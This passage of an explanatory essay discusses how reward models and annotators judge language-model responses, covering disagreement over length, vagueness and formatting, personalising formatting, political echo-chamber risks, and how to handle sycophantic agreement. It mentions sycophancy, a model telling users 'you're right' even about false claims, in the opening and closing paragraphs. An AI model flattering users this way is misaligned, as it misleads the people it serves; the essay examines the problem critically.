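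The counterfactual pairs involve similar decisions. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the reward models with the majority view of three people, who often disagreed. Their published agreement figures imply that, among pairs with a majority, all three people agreed on only about 16% for length and about 22% for sycophancy. The participants for these features were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom, so people elsewhere might have disagreed in other ways. The method seemed to work best for vagueness, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. Their standard may well be sound for technical answers, but someone who wants a quick overview might prefer the broader response.

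Annotators in Community Alignment differed most over whether a response should use paragraphs or bullet points, and next most over whether a requested draft should come as prose or as an outline or template. If a developer removed the average preference for lists as an artefact, many people who find lists useful would be worse off, but leaving it in place fails the minority who prefer prose.

Movva and colleagues suggest that developers look for features on which people differ, decide which are safe to personalise, and collect a few more choices from each user about those features alone. They recommend formatting because it carries little risk. When they chose pairs with an especially large difference in formatting, they could learn a person's taste from fewer examples. Political preferences also varied between groups of annotators, but adapting to them could leave users hearing only views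 they already hold.

A developer could treat "you're right" in a similar way, letting users choose how warmly the model agrees with true claims while training it to correct false ones for everyone. This works for a claim about which country produces the most rice, because anyone can check it. It doesn't work when a user describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was at fault. The annotator, like the model, has only the user's account, and so can't check whether "you're right" was an error.
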